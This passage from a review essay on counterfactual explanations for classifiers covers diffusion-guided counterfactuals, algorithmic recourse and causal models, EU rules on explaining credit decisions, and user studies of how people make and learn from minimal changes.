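The SCE algorithm trains a second network to imitate the classifier with fewer small quirks, and uses that network to guide a diffusion model. It prevents each new counterfactual from repeating the changes in earlier ones, and checks every change in predicted class on the original classifier.

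One of their experiments resembles the watermark case. They added a copyright tag to portraits so that it tended to appear with smiling, and trained a classifier on them. A simulated user who always knew the right answer then used each method's counterfactuals to correct the training data, and they retrained the classifier. The last column below gives the share of the classifier's errors that this removed on portraits without the tag. FastDiME is a faster relative of DiME.

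| Method | Flips the classifier | Share of flips that also fool a separately trained imitation | Diversity of counterfactuals | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 1.8 | 37.8% |
| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 0.0 | 3.0% |
| FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 0.1 | 8.3% |
| SCE | 94.0% | 100% | 30.9 | 69.6% |

DiME changes the classifier's decision nearly as often as SCE does, but its counterfactuals were almost useless for repairing the classifier. The last column is the most persuasive because it measures whether the explanations helped with anything. The test with an imitation favours SCE because SCE uses an imitation in its own search. SCE also did worse than ACE on the original portraits without tags, where it flipped 81% of the smiles and ACE flipped 99%.

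The experiments don't support abandoning generators. When Bender and colleagues tested SCE without its diffusion model on synthetic pictures of squares, the share of errors removed fell from 93.4% to 32.8% because many of the counterfactuals became adversarial.

A later method tries from the start to separate the reasons for a classifier's decision. In the portraits, blond hair tends to go with being female and wearing heavy makeup, and many methods change all three together. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) change one component at a time and keep those whose edits flip the real classifier. Using this method, they found that a network that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars relied partly on a view down a receding railway track. Correcting this shortcut removed about a fifth of the network's errors,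 although it was already more than 96% accurate.

### Which property matters depends on the purpose

The best defense of realistic counterfactuals is that an explanation has to be understandable to explain anything. An ordinary image network can confidently label an image of static as a cat. If that is what a network has learned about cats, a person will learn little from a faithful counterfactual except that the network is strange. A realistic counterfactual is also true, since the classifier does give it the new label. It misleads only when someone takes it for the main or only reason for the classifier's decision.

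This is a good argument against asking for faithfulness alone, but it only supports asking for readability as well, and an image can be readable without being plausible. Anyone can understand a picture of a pear with a watermark printed across it, even if it doesn't look like a real photograph of an apple.

For debugging, faithfulness to the classifier should come first. Kelly and colleagues argue that in medicine, a counterfactual that models a disease has to be clinically plausible, but one that audits a classifier doesn't. An auditor needs to see a small change that makes the classifier report a tumour, even if no doctor would call it one. Their method finds the most similar scan that the classifier labels as diseased and identifies a minimal set of pixels sufficient for that label. It then shifts a small patch of the healthy scan towards those pixels' values until the label flips. On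 brain scans and photographs of skin lesions, the results stayed closer to the originals than those of methods that use generators. Closeness alone doesn't make them better explanations, since adversarial attacks stay close too, but every change can be traced to a scan that the classifier had already labelled.

A counterfactual offered as advice needs to be plausible. The applicant whose bank uses the odd rule can't honestly make her payslips and tax return disagree, so she can't use a counterfactual that requires it. "Raise your income to 0.3" hides the flaw in the rule, but she will get the loan if she follows it.

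Someone contesting a decision needs a counterfactual that is both faithful and readable, but making it realistic can make it less useful to her. Suppose a generator has learned that race and income are correlated in the bank's data. It may change both to produce a more typical applicant, and then she can't show that race made the difference. The law-school counterfactuals that changed a Black student's race were useful as evidence because the search could change race alone, whether or not the result was a typical student.

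## When can a person act on a counterfactual?

A plausible counterfactual describes someone who could easily exist, but the person receiving the explanation may have no way of becoming that person. If a bank tells a refused applicant of 50 that it would have approved her at 35, it describes an ordinary customer, but she can't become younger. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, use credit scores as an example. The data may well contain people just like the applicant but with higher scores, so a counterfactual that raises her score is plausible. But she can't set her score directly and can only do things like save more and wait for it to rise.

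A counterfactual is actionable if it changes only what the affected person can change, in a direction and by an amount possible for her. In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) call a person's ability to reverse a model's decision by making such changes "recourse". They point out that even a simple, fully transparent model can leave people without recourse.

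### What can change, and at what cost

Some features, such as race, are immutable. Others can change in only one direction. Age only increases, and "has a PhD" can change from no to yes but not back. The number of credit cards can rise or fall, but only by whole cards. Ustun and colleagues would also exclude some changes that people can make but that a lender should not ask for, such as getting married. These constraints can't be inferred from the data, so someone has to specify them for every feature. In Joshi and colleagues' comparison on credit data, the counterfactual that changed a client's marital status came from Ustun and colleagues' own method. That method can change marital status only if its users list it as changeable.

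Karimi and colleagues add a category for features, such as credit scores, that can change but that nobody can change directly. A search should change these features only as a result of other changes. Karimi and colleagues also argue that the causes of an immutable feature must be immutable, so an algorithm that treats race as fixed must treat birthplace as fixed too.

The changes that remain are not equally hard. Ustun and colleagues measure cost in percentiles, so that dollars and years share a scale:

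$$\text{cost}(a;x)=\max_j\,\bigl|Q_j(x_j+a_j)-Q_j(x_j)\bigr|$$

Here x_j is the person's value for feature j, a_j is the change to it, and Q_j gives the share of the population at or below a value. A cost of 0.25 means she has to move past a quarter of the population in at least one feature.

By this measure, moving from the 50th to the 55th percentile of income has the same cost as moving from the 90th to the 95th, which is probably wrong. They therefore propose a second cost for advice to individuals, based on the logarithm of the share of people above the person. Moving from the 50th to the 55th percentile shrinks that share from 50% to 45%, for a cost of 0.11. Moving from the 90th to the 95th shrinks it from 10% to 5%, for a cost of 0.69.

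### Proving that no change will work

When an ordinary search finds no counterfactual, there may still be one that it missed. Ustun and colleagues wanted to be able to prove that no permitted change would reverse a decision, so they wrote the search as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. It works for linear classifiers. Here w_j is the weight on feature j, w₀ is the constant, and a score of at least 0 means approval. For each feature that the person can act on, the user supplies a menu of permitted changes a_jk, each with a cost c_jk. The program is

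$$\min\sum_{j,k}c_{jk}v_{jk}\quad\text{subject to}\quad w_0+\sum_j w_j(x_j+a_j)\ge 0,\quad a_j=\sum_k a_{jk}v_{jk},\quad u_j+\sum_k v_{jk}=1$$

Each v_jk is 1 if the solution uses change k for feature j, and u_j is 1 if the feature stays as it is. The first condition requires the new score to be high enough, and the last requires exactly one of these variables to be 1 for each feature. Immutable features have no changes to choose from, so they keep their values.

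In Ustun and colleagues' experiments, the solver took less than a tenth of a second to return either the easiest action or a proof that none existed. They then forbid the combination of features it has just used and run it again to build a list of alternatives, called a flipset. One refused client could have reversed the decision by making a latest payment of $790 instead of nothing. She could also have paid $515 and had a zero balance in two of the last six months instead of one, or left the payment unchanged and had a zero balance in four. The proof covers only the changes the solver is allowed to consider, so a user who sets the limits too tightly will wrongly conclude that people cannot change the decision.

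"Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification" audits models trained on 30,000 credit-card customers to predict who would miss a payment. Customers could change their spending and payments, and could raise their level of education but not lower it. The models differed in the strength of a penalty that pushes weights to zero, so a stronger penalty leaves fewer features in use. With weak penalties, everyone the model refused could do something to change the decision. With stronger ones, some people could do nothing, and for the rest the median size of the change needed rose from 0.20 to 0.39. The error rate hardly changed, so a bank that compared the models on accuracy would not have seen this difference.

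They locked and unlocked one feature at a time and traced the problem to a column that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted on a loan, which nobody can undo. They suggest recording whether the person has defaulted *recently*, because a default stops being recent as time passes.

Unrepresentative training data can have a similar effect. In a second experiment, Ustun and colleagues left everyone under 35 out of the training data, as may happen when young people have too little credit history to be included. The median cost for young adults was then 0.66, compared with 0.14 for a model trained on all ages, although both models approved the same share of applicants.

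### When one change brings others with it

The integer program, like the original search for counterfactuals, normally treats each feature as if it could be changed without affecting the others. Karimi and colleagues object that in real life changing one feature often changes others.

Suppose a bank approves anyone whose income plus twice their savings is at least 80, in thousands. An applicant with an income of 50 and savings of 10 scores 70. If nothing else changes, she needs 10 more in income or 5 more in savings.

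People who earn more tend to save more, however. Karimi and colleagues describe such links with a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each feature depends on the others and on background factors u particular to the person. Here the only equation needed is

$$\text{savings}=0.3\times\text{income}+u$$

The calculation has three steps:

1. Find the applicant's own u from her present figures. Since 10 = 0.3 × 50 + u, her u is −5. She has 5 less saved than someone with the same income and a u of zero.
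2. Raise her income by δ and keep u fixed.
3. Work out what follows. Her savings become 10 + 0.3δ, and her score becomes 70 + δ + 2 × 0.3δ = 70 + 1.6δ.

The score reaches 80 when δ is 6.25. Her income is then 56.25 and her savings are 11.875. If she had followed the first piece of advice and raised her income by 10, she would have scored 86 and earned 3.75 more than she needed to.

The figure of 10 is correct for the bank's rule, since someone with an income of 60 and savings of 10 would just qualify for the loan. That comparison is also the better near miss for learning the rule, because only one feature differs. The easier route changes two features but takes only one action. Whether something counts as a single change therefore depends on whether we count features or actions.

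Karimi and colleagues therefore search over actions instead of altered inputs, and use the causal model to predict the result of each action. They prove that, if the causal model is right, the easiest action found this way never takes more effort than one read off an ordinary counterfactual. This is nearly true by definition, since the search includes the ordinary action.

Ignoring causes can also lead to advice that doesn't work. In another of their examples, a model predicts the yield of a rice paddy, and the counterfactual advice is to move the paddy to higher ground. But moving 100 metres uphill also lowers the temperature by about 1°C, which may cancel the benefit.

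Karimi and colleagues tried the method on real credit data with a 32-year-old man who wanted $1,938 over 24 months. When they treated the features as independent, the option that took him the least effort was to wait six years. When they accounted for how the features affect one another, it was to wait one year and ask for $800 less, and they predicted that the smaller loan would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. They estimated that this option took 42% less effort. For 50 refused people, the advice that ignored causes took on average 39% more effort with one classifier and 65% more with another. These savings are theoretical, since nobody followed the advice to see whether it worked. The researchers assumed which features affect which, fitted the equations by linear regression and used the result to score both kinds of advice.

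People who argue for using causal models admit that the true model is rarely known, but they reply that treating features as independent is also a causal model, and usually a bad one. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) mentions a partial remedy, which is to put bounds on the expected effect of an action instead of claiming to know it exactly.

### What the distance hides

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that features are not actions. "Increase your income" could mean finding a better job, asking for a raise or working longer hours. If the lender also counts length of employment, a new job resets it, and the applicant may reach the income target and still be refused. If she waits for a raise, both features improve and a smaller raise may be enough. She can't learn about either effect from a counterfactual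 that lists only income.

Their second objection is that distances hide value judgements. Suppose an applicant could get a loan with $7,000 more income or one more year in her job. Lenders normally set the scales from the spread of values in their own data. If one lender's scale makes $5,000 equivalent to a year of employment, the extra income counts as 1.4 years, so the nearest counterfactual is another year in her job. Another lender with exactly the same rule might have a scale that makes $10,000 equivalent to a year. The extra income then counts as 0.7 years and becomes the nearest counterfactual. Neither scale measures which change is easier for her. That may depend on whether she is ill, has a new baby or needs the money by spring.

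A lender could ask about all this, or buy the information. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender has to pry into her life to give advice that respects her choices. The lender also chooses which of many true counterfactuals to show. It could pick one that leads to a loan at the interest rate most profitable to it, and she might never learn that a different change would have got her a cheaper loan. If it always shows what is easiest to change, it may hide that the decision depended mainly on something like race.

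They add that lenders retrain their models, so the advice may be out of date by the time she has followed it. The advice can also mislead her if the model favours people with two to four years in a job over people with five, because she may stay past the favoured range.

Most of these points have replies. Wachter and colleagues had already suggested calculating changes in income and career together, and Barocas and colleagues credit them with proposing that a counterfactual should bind the lender as a promise, even if the model later changes. Ustun and colleagues suggest listing the undisclosed features that must stay the same, or recommending slightly more than the minimum change as a buffer. Showing an applicant several different counterfactuals, or giving her a tool for trying out changes, lets her judge how hard each change would be for her without having to tell anyone.

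Such a tool is probably the most useful of these replies, because it leaves the choice with the person who knows how difficult each change would be. But Barocas and colleagues point out that anyone with enough of its answers can reconstruct the model, so firms that want to keep the model secret won't offer the tool. It also can't help an applicant who doesn't know how a new job would change the other entries in her file.

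### Better prospects or only a better score

The applicant with an income of 50 and savings of 10 can get her loan by adding 5 to her savings. She might spend less for a year, or borrow 5 from her brother the day before she applies. The bank's software receives the same two numbers, 50 and 15, either way. But only saving makes her more likely to repay, since borrowing leaves her with another debt.

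Karimi and colleagues use borrowing from family as an ordinary example of how someone might raise a bank balance. Their method would count this borrowing as a success because their causal model covers the features and the bank's decision, but not whether the applicant repays the bank. Barocas and colleagues treat gaming as another case in which features fail to match actions, since the applicant reaches the number in a different way from the one the lender had in mind.

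Some of Ustun and colleagues' flipsets contain changes that only affect the score. Several for German credit data include getting a telephone. One for a 28-year-old includes having one payment 60 to 89 days late instead of none, which a lender could hardly recommend. Such changes, like the two extra pets on the loan form, are poor advice, though they do show that the classifier's rule is absurd.

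Telling the two kinds of change apart requires knowing which features actually affect repayment, and a classifier trained on correlations can't provide that knowledge. Where it exists, Ustun and colleagues suggest running the audit twice. The first run allows changes only to features that affect creditworthiness, such as income. The second also allows changes to features that are easy to manipulate, such as social media presence. If approval requires much less change in the second run, applicants can get approved more easily by gaming the model than by improving their creditworthiness.

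Removing every feature that people can fake can leave some people without recourse, because immutable features are among the hardest to fake and the model may then rely on them. Gaming can hurt the borrower as well as the bank, since she may get a loan she can't repay. If many applicants do it, savings will predict repayment less well, the bank will retrain its model, and the advice will stop working for those who saved honestly.

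### Which changes people say they would choose

Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, asked people to imagine that a lender had refused them and to choose between two counterfactuals. Each changed some combination of income, credit score, type of employment, education and the amount requested. The researchers compared the choices with a weighted form of proximity:

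$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{|x_i-x'_i|}{\text{range}_i}$$

With every weight w_i equal to 1, this is plain proximity. A larger weight means that the feature is harder to change.

In a pilot, 20 online workers each judged 20 pairs of options. They chose the option favoured by plain proximity in 63.81% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers used only pairs in which plain proximity favoured one option and their own set of weights favoured the other, so the figure depends on how good those weights were. The weights were not good. For example, they treated asking for a smaller loan as easier than moving from the private sector to a government job, but one worker would have preferred to change jobs.

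In the main study, 41 people each took part in two interviews. The researchers used each person's choices in the first interview to derive a separate set of weights for that person. In the second interview, participants chose the option that was closer by their own weights over one that was closer by plain proximity 80.2% of the time.

The interviewers also made a preferred option gradually more demanding until the participant gave it up. Many had a definite limit. One participant would not consider an income rise of more than 20%, because it would mean changing jobs. People chose round and exact numbers about equally often.

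Choudhury and colleagues combined these findings in a two-stage model. A person first discards any option that exceeds one of her limits, then takes the closest remaining option, measured by her own weights. Only 32 of the 369 scenarios left the participant with two acceptable options, and the model predicted the choice correctly in 27 of them (84.37%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 93%. The researchers also derived the model from the same study, and they acknowledge that it may fit those participants too closely. The 80.2% is better evidence that how hard a change is depends on the person, though it too is based on what people said they would do about an imaginary loan.

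### What the law asks for

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of the argument over whether the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to an explanation. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her as a poor risk. The court held that she has "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the assessment worked and of its result. The company that made the assessment must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a form she can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

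According to the judgment, the Austrian court "could" find it sufficient to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different outcome. That comes close to describing a counterfactual explanation, but the judgment doesn't make one mandatory. It also doesn't require the smallest change to the data. The words "actually applied" suggest that the explanation should describe the model faithfully, so a realistic example that conceals the real reason might not be enough.

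A company can't refuse an access request simply by calling its method a trade secret. It must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. But on 19 March 2026 the EU Court of Justice ruled that a company may refuse a request made solely to obtain compensation, as reported in Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of abusive request for access*.

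A new directive on consumer credit, which has applied since 20 November 2026, also gives borrowers a more specific right. It extends to loans below €200 and to buy-now-pay-later products, according to the European Parliament's *Consumer credits* (2023). Demokraatti's *Velaksi ostaminen muuttui nyt* (2026) reported that day that lenders in Finland must now generally check whether customers can afford even interest-free credit.

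The directive, as published by the Council of the European Union, lets a consumer demand a clear explanation whenever an assessment of her creditworthiness involves automated processing. She can also give her own view and ask the lender to review the decision. The data protection rules that the court interpreted are narrower and cover decisions based *solely* on such processing. The directive doesn't mention counterfactuals, but it bars lenders from using social networks as a source, which removes an easily manipulated feature and a way of prying into applicants' lives.

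American law has long required lenders to give reasons for a refusal, usually no more than four. Barocas and colleagues explain that a lender can give a reason as vague as "length of residence" without saying whether it was too short. One officially suggested method is to pick the features on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just qualified. This may identify what counted most against her, but she may not be able to change it.

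European law doesn't require the explanation to be actionable either. The court says the explanation's main purpose is to let people express their view of a decision and contest it. In the Austrian case, an expert listed date of birth, address and sex among the data the company might have to disclose. If the customer learned that she would have got the phone contract had she been a man, she would have a strong reason to contest the decision, even though the explanation gave her nothing she could act on.

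## Do people make, prefer and learn from the smallest change?

Designers who search for the smallest change assume that people find small changes easier to understand and more useful than large ones, but few have tested this. Delaney and colleagues cite a survey in which only about 7% of papers on counterfactual explanations had compared rival methods by testing them on people. Existing experiments have produced conflicting results, partly because some researchers asked people to make counterfactuals, some used counterfactuals to teach people, and others only asked people which ones they liked.

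### Editing misread digits

Delaney and colleagues asked people to produce counterfactual explanations, as the algorithms do. Their network, trained on MNIST, labelled 98.93% of the test digits correctly, and they took 50 of the 107 it got wrong. Forty-two computer science students in Dublin edited each digit with an on-screen pen and eraser. They were told, for example, that the image was a 5 that the program had labelled a 3, and were asked to make changes that would help the program label it as a 5. Half of the students were asked to make "the smallest possible changes needed".

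Four algorithms edited the same digits: the Wachter method, CEM, Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype method, and REVISE. The students made larger edits than the first three in both L1 and L2 distance. REVISE, which redraws the whole digit, made larger changes than the students in L1 and changes of about the same size in L2. Students given the "smallest possible" instruction made smaller edits than the other students, but still larger ones than the first three algorithms, which limit their changes to individual pixels.

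For these comparisons, Delaney and colleagues averaged all the students' versions of each digit into one image. Averaging can't have exaggerated the size of the edits, because the average image is never farther from the original than the individual images are on average. But it may have made the edits look more typical than they were, since it fades any stroke that only one student drew.

The researchers also measured how confident the network was in the new labels. They ran it many times on each image, switching off a different random selection of its units each time, and averaged the probability it gave the target class. Another score measures how accurate a simple classifier is when trained only on the edited images. A score of 100 would mean it was as accurate as when trained on prototypes.

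| Who made the edit | Confidence, digits | Confidence, doodles | Value as training examples, digits | Value as training examples, doodles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter method | 0.62 | 0.34 | 42.7 | 41.3 |
| CEM | 0.59 | 0.19 | 43.2 | 41.5 |
| Prototype method | 0.66 | 0.31 | 49.3 | 45.9 |
| REVISE | 0.33 | 0.16 | 45.8 | 49.4 |
| People | 0.94 | 0.71 | 50.1 | 56.0 |

People's edits were well inside the target class, while the algorithms' edits were much closer to the decision boundary, as expected of a method that stops once the label changes. People's digits were barely better training examples than the prototype method's. But on a measure of image similarity based on the network, people's edits were closer to the prototypes than any algorithm's, for both digits and doodles.

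The doodles came from a Google collection of drawings that people had made in 20 seconds each. Five more participants edited 30 of them, so this part was only a pilot. People added rotor blades to a helicopter that the network had labelled a mushroom, and they completed an unfinished slice of pizza. For the helicopter, three of the algorithms changed a few pixels almost imperceptibly, and REVISE found no counterfactual.

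Delaney and colleagues conclude that people do look for minimal differences, but in meaning instead of pixels, and that they also consider what is typical of the target class. The rotor blades fit this conclusion because they take a lot of ink to draw but are one difference to anyone who thinks of a helicopter as a set of parts.

The conclusion about prototypes is less secure, because the people editing the drawing of a helicopter already saw it as a helicopter. Their edits had to change only the network's label. They were making a poor example clearer, and the sensible way to do that is to make it more typical. They also had no way of knowing when they had changed enough. Delaney and colleagues describe buttons for drawing, erasing and starting again, but no display of the network's current label. An algorithm can check the label after every step, but a student who can't see it will probably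 keep editing until the digit looks unmistakable, even when told to make the smallest change.

A fairer comparison would ask people to turn a clear 3 into an 8. Most would probably close the open side with one or two strokes and stop, without worrying whether the result was a typical 8. If so, people would also be making small changes that cross their own boundary between 3s and 8s, though they would measure those changes in different units from the algorithms.

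### Which alternatives come to mind

The participants drew more often than they erased, although the tool allowed both. Delaney and colleagues connect this with the work of Ruth Byrne, a psychologist who studies how people imagine alternatives to what happened. She found that people more often imagine adding something to a situation than removing something from it. Under L1 or L2 distance, inking a pixel and erasing it are changes of the same size.

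*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) reviews other regularities that psychologists have found. People think "if only" more when something has gone badly or unexpectedly. They tend to imagine undoing recent events, events that somebody could have controlled, and unusual events. A driver who crashes on an unfamiliar road may well wish she had taken her usual one, but she is less likely to wish she had tried an unfamiliar road after crashing on her usual one. The two routes differ by the same amount in both cases, so no ordinary measure of distance can capture this preference.

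It may help explain the edited doodles, because a helicopter without blades is unusual and adding blades makes it normal. The link is only an analogy, though, since most of this research is about events in people's lives or in stories. The research also concerns the alternatives people think of unprompted, which may not be the ones they learn most from.

### Learning to feed aliens

Kuhl and colleagues tested learning with an online game in which players look after a pack of aliens and work out what to feed them. Players can give up to six leaves of each of five plants, and the pack grows or shrinks depending on its diet. Plant 2 makes the aliens multiply, but only if the player also gives one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four leaves of plant 5. Plants 1 and 3 do nothing. A decision tree, a program that reaches its answer through a chain of if–then questions, had learned this rule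 from data and set the growth rate.

The game had twelve rounds. After every second round, it showed players what they could have fed the aliens to get a better result. One group saw the closest counterfactuals, while the other saw counterfactuals that had to come from the training data, much like nearest unlike neighbours. The researchers had thinned out the data so that the two kinds would differ. They expected the real cases to teach better, because players would see diets representative of the data.

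The opposite happened. By the last round, players who saw the closest counterfactuals had larger packs, with a gap of 1.1 standard deviations (researchers usually call 0.8 large). Over the whole game the effect was much weaker. The difference in how the groups progressed accounted for about 3% of the variation (p = 0.017), and their averages across all the rounds didn't reliably differ (p = 0.112). These results come from 74 of the 100 players Kuhl and colleagues recruited, after they removed those who had rushed, failed attention checks or repeated the same answers.

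There are several reasons for caution about the final gap. The pack multiplies each round, so a small advantage in feeding grows into a big difference in numbers. A pack of 10 that grows by 20% a round reaches 89 after twelve rounds, and one that grows by 30% reaches 233. The exclusions were also uneven, with 10 players removed from one group and 16 from the other. The paper also reports a significant gap in round eleven, but it seems to have swapped the test statistics for the last two rounds. With the correct statistic, the reported p-value of 0.012 for round eleven matches the test's result before any correction for comparing twelve rounds. The result for the last round would survive that correction.

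Kuhl and colleagues offer several explanations. The players were new to the alien world and didn't know which diets were normal, so a likely diet meant no more to them than an unlikely one. People may also find an alternative believable when it resembles what happened, as the closest counterfactuals did. Players who saw how narrowly they had missed a better result may have tried harder. Larger differences may also have been harder to keep in mind. The researchers acknowledge that their experiment can't separate these explanations. The players' opinions don't separate them either, because both groups found the feedback about equally helpful and usable.

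Near-miss teaching suggests another explanation. A better diet taken from the training data will often also differ from the player's in plants 1 and 3, and those differences are irrelevant, like the green paint on the arch. The closest counterfactual is less likely to include them, so the players who saw it should have found it easier to work out which plants mattered.

When asked at the end of the game which plants were relevant, players who had seen the closest counterfactuals classified 2.85 out of five correctly on average, compared with 3.21 for players who had seen real cases and 2.5 for guessing. The difference between the groups wasn't significant, but only the players who saw real cases did reliably better than guessing. The two groups scored almost the same when asked which plants were irrelevant. So the closest counterfactuals helped people feed the aliens but didn't help them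 identify which plants mattered. That might be enough for an applicant who only wants the loan, but someone who wants to contest a refusal must be able to say what the decision depended on.

Closest counterfactuals did at least help players learn in a companion study, *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022), where the same researchers compared them with no explanation. Players without explanations learned so little that the researchers ran an easier version to test whether anyone could learn the game unaided. Delaney and colleagues describe a less encouraging result from Jasper van der Waa and colleagues, who used a simulated app that advised people with diabetes on insulin. Counterfactuals didn't make people better at predicting the app's advice, and people followed that advice even when it was wrong. Kuhl and colleagues suspect that counterfactuals helped in their game because players had a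 goal and acted on the feedback in each round.

### Telling birds apart

To learn from a pair of cases, a person has to notice how they differ. Dedre Gentner and Arthur Markman reported in 1994, in a paper subtitled "No difference without similarity", that this is easier when the cases have a lot in common. In an example that Rabold and colleagues take from them, a light bulb is easier to explain by contrasting it with a candle than with a cat. A bulb and a candle both give light, so we can compare how they do it. A cat differs from a bulb in many ways, but hardly any feature of one corresponds to a feature of the other.

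Several teams have tested counterfactuals as lessons in telling similar birds apart. Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, took photographs of two species and searched for a patch in the first to replace with one from the second, choosing the pair that would most raise the network's score for the second species. Learners saw nine training photographs and then five test photographs of species called only Alpha and Bravo. When they made a mistake in training, some saw the two patches highlighted. Others saw only the region that mattered most for the network's own label, with no comparison, and the rest learned only that they were wrong.

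The 26 learners, all graduate students in machine learning, averaged 78.8% on the test with the counterfactual patches, 74.3% with the single region and 71.1% with no explanation. If the explanations made no difference, chance would still produce a gap as large as the one between the patches and no explanation about 13% of the time, and a gap as large as the one between the patches and the single region about 49% of the time. Researchers normally want that figure to be below 5%. Nine people who knew nothing about machine learning improved more, from 61.7% to 72.4%, but that is a very small group. Delaney and colleagues estimate that the main test needed more than 100 participants.

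*SCOUT* (2020) criticises this test because learners could see the whole bird and might have picked up clues outside the patches. Its own test darkened everything outside the highlighted regions and used two warblers that people can't distinguish by colour alone. Learners scored 95% after seeing the regions its algorithm chose, 60% after seeing random regions, and 77% after seeing the whole photographs undarkened. The last group did worse than the first despite having more information, as Winston might have predicted, because they had to find the relevant difference among all the others.

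That result comes from a single pair of species. *Making Heads or Tails* (2022) describes a much larger test, with 25 learners and 155 pairs, in which the birds' names were hidden because a name like "Red Headed Woodpecker" gives the answer away. SCOUT's method scored 77.4% in this test, so its earlier 95% was probably due in part to the choice of birds.

*Making Heads or Tails* also tested whether the two patches need to show the same part of the bird. Goyal and colleagues' search doesn't require this, and in one of their examples it replaces a bird's head with another bird's long legs. The newer method favours swapping a beak for a beak or a wing for a wing. With randomly chosen photographs, learners scored 80.5% with the newer method and 76.7% with the older one. With photographs the researchers selected because the newer method matched parts much better, the scores were 82.1% and 64.3%.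 Because this selection favours the newer method, the second gap doesn't show how much better it is in general. It does suggest that people learn much less from a contrast between parts that don't correspond, as we would expect from Gentner and Markman's work.

Preferring swaps between matching parts can make the change larger. When the researchers added only this preference to Goyal and colleagues' search, the average number of swaps needed to flip the network's label rose from 5.5 to 6.8. The full method needed only 3.9, mainly because it could choose from several photographs of the other species. With the same photographs to choose from, the smallest change was often not the one with the best-matched parts.

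### What people say would help

Rabold and colleagues asked 73 people what they would find helpful in an explanation. Participants imagined telling a friend from another culture what a grandfather is, or showing a five-year-old son how to build an arch. They could give a general rule, an example, a near miss or a far miss, which is a non-example that differs more than a near miss does. For "grandfather", the near miss was Jodie, the grandmother, and the far miss was a grandson.

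People chose between two kinds of explanation at a time, and each kind was paired with each of the others, so even the most popular kind could receive at most half of all the choices. For "grandfather", people chose the rule in 43% of all choices, the example in 37%, the near miss in 17% and the far miss in 3%. For the arch, they chose the example in 45%, the rule in 30%, the near miss in 18% and the far miss in 8%. In both cases, people chose the near miss in only about a third of the pairs that included it.

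Participants also rated how well each explanation served three purposes, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (absolutely):

| Purpose | Rule | Example | Near miss | Far miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather: the general concept | 4.97 | 4.52 | 2.93 | 2.19 |
| Grandfather: why this case belongs | 4.14 | 4.70 | 2.49 | 2.37 |
| Grandfather: what the concept excludes | 2.95 | 2.62 | 4.30 | 3.67 |
| Arch: the general concept | 4.45 | 4.70 | 2.70 | 2.36 |
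| Arch: why this case belongs | 4.56 | 4.27 | 2.74 | 2.38 |
| Arch: what the concept excludes | 3.25 | 2.73 | 3.95 | 3.82 |

Near misses ranked third for the first two purposes and first for showing what a concept excludes. For arches, however, the near miss scored only 0.13 points higher than the far miss. Rabold and colleagues suggest this is because the concept is so simple that almost any non-example shows what is missing.

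When participants could choose two explanations, they nearly always picked a rule and an example for "grandfather". For the arch, they most often picked an example and a near miss, which is how Winston's lesson begins. But all these results are opinions about teaching from people who already knew both concepts, so they can't show whether near misses teach people what a concept excludes.

Delaney and colleagues describe another experiment that found an advantage for examples. Carrie Cai and colleagues had 1,150 people draw doodles for a classifier to recognise. When the classifier got a doodle wrong, seeing other drawings of the intended object improved people's understanding of the system, but seeing similar drawings of different objects didn't. People shown the different objects may have had a harder task, because those drawings could come from up to three classes at once.

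### Ratings and the standard scores

Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, checked whether the scores researchers normally compute for counterfactuals agree with people's opinions of them. They used Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype method to make 85 counterfactuals for classifiers that predict whether a mushroom is poisonous, how obese someone is, or whether someone has heart disease. The 167 participants judged whether the explanations were understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying, and whether the predicted class was accurate. On average, about 24 people rated each counterfactual.

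The researchers compared these ratings with seven computed scores, including the number of features changed, the L1 size of the change and the distance to real examples. Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with the combined rating. The trust score measures how much closer the altered case is to real members of its new class than to members of any other class. Its correlation with the rating was 0.31, which accounts for about 9% of the variation. The other six correlations were below 0.1 in absolute value.

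The overall figures combine datasets with different results. For mushrooms, several scores, including the number and size of the changes, correlated with some of the ratings at between −0.38 and −0.64. For obesity, other scores correlated with ratings at between 0.37 and 0.52. For heart disease, no correlation was significant. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people wanted smaller changes for mushrooms and more comprehensive ones for obesity.

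This reading assumes that higher ratings were more favorable. But participants answered on a scale from 1 ("Definitely Yes") to 4 ("Definitely No"), and the paper doesn't mention reversing it before calculating the correlations. If the scale wasn't reversed, a negative correlation for the number of changes would mean that people preferred more changes to the mushrooms. Most of the correlations are weak either way, because reversing the scale changes only their signs.

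The study was also too small to detect moderate correlations within a dataset. With 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, it had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true value was at least 0.5. Liedeker and colleagues reply that a score with a correlation below 0.3 would be of little practical use. That is fair, but it doesn't address correlations between 0.3 and 0.5. Seven scores, six ratings and three datasets also gave 126 correlations, about six of which would be significant by chance.

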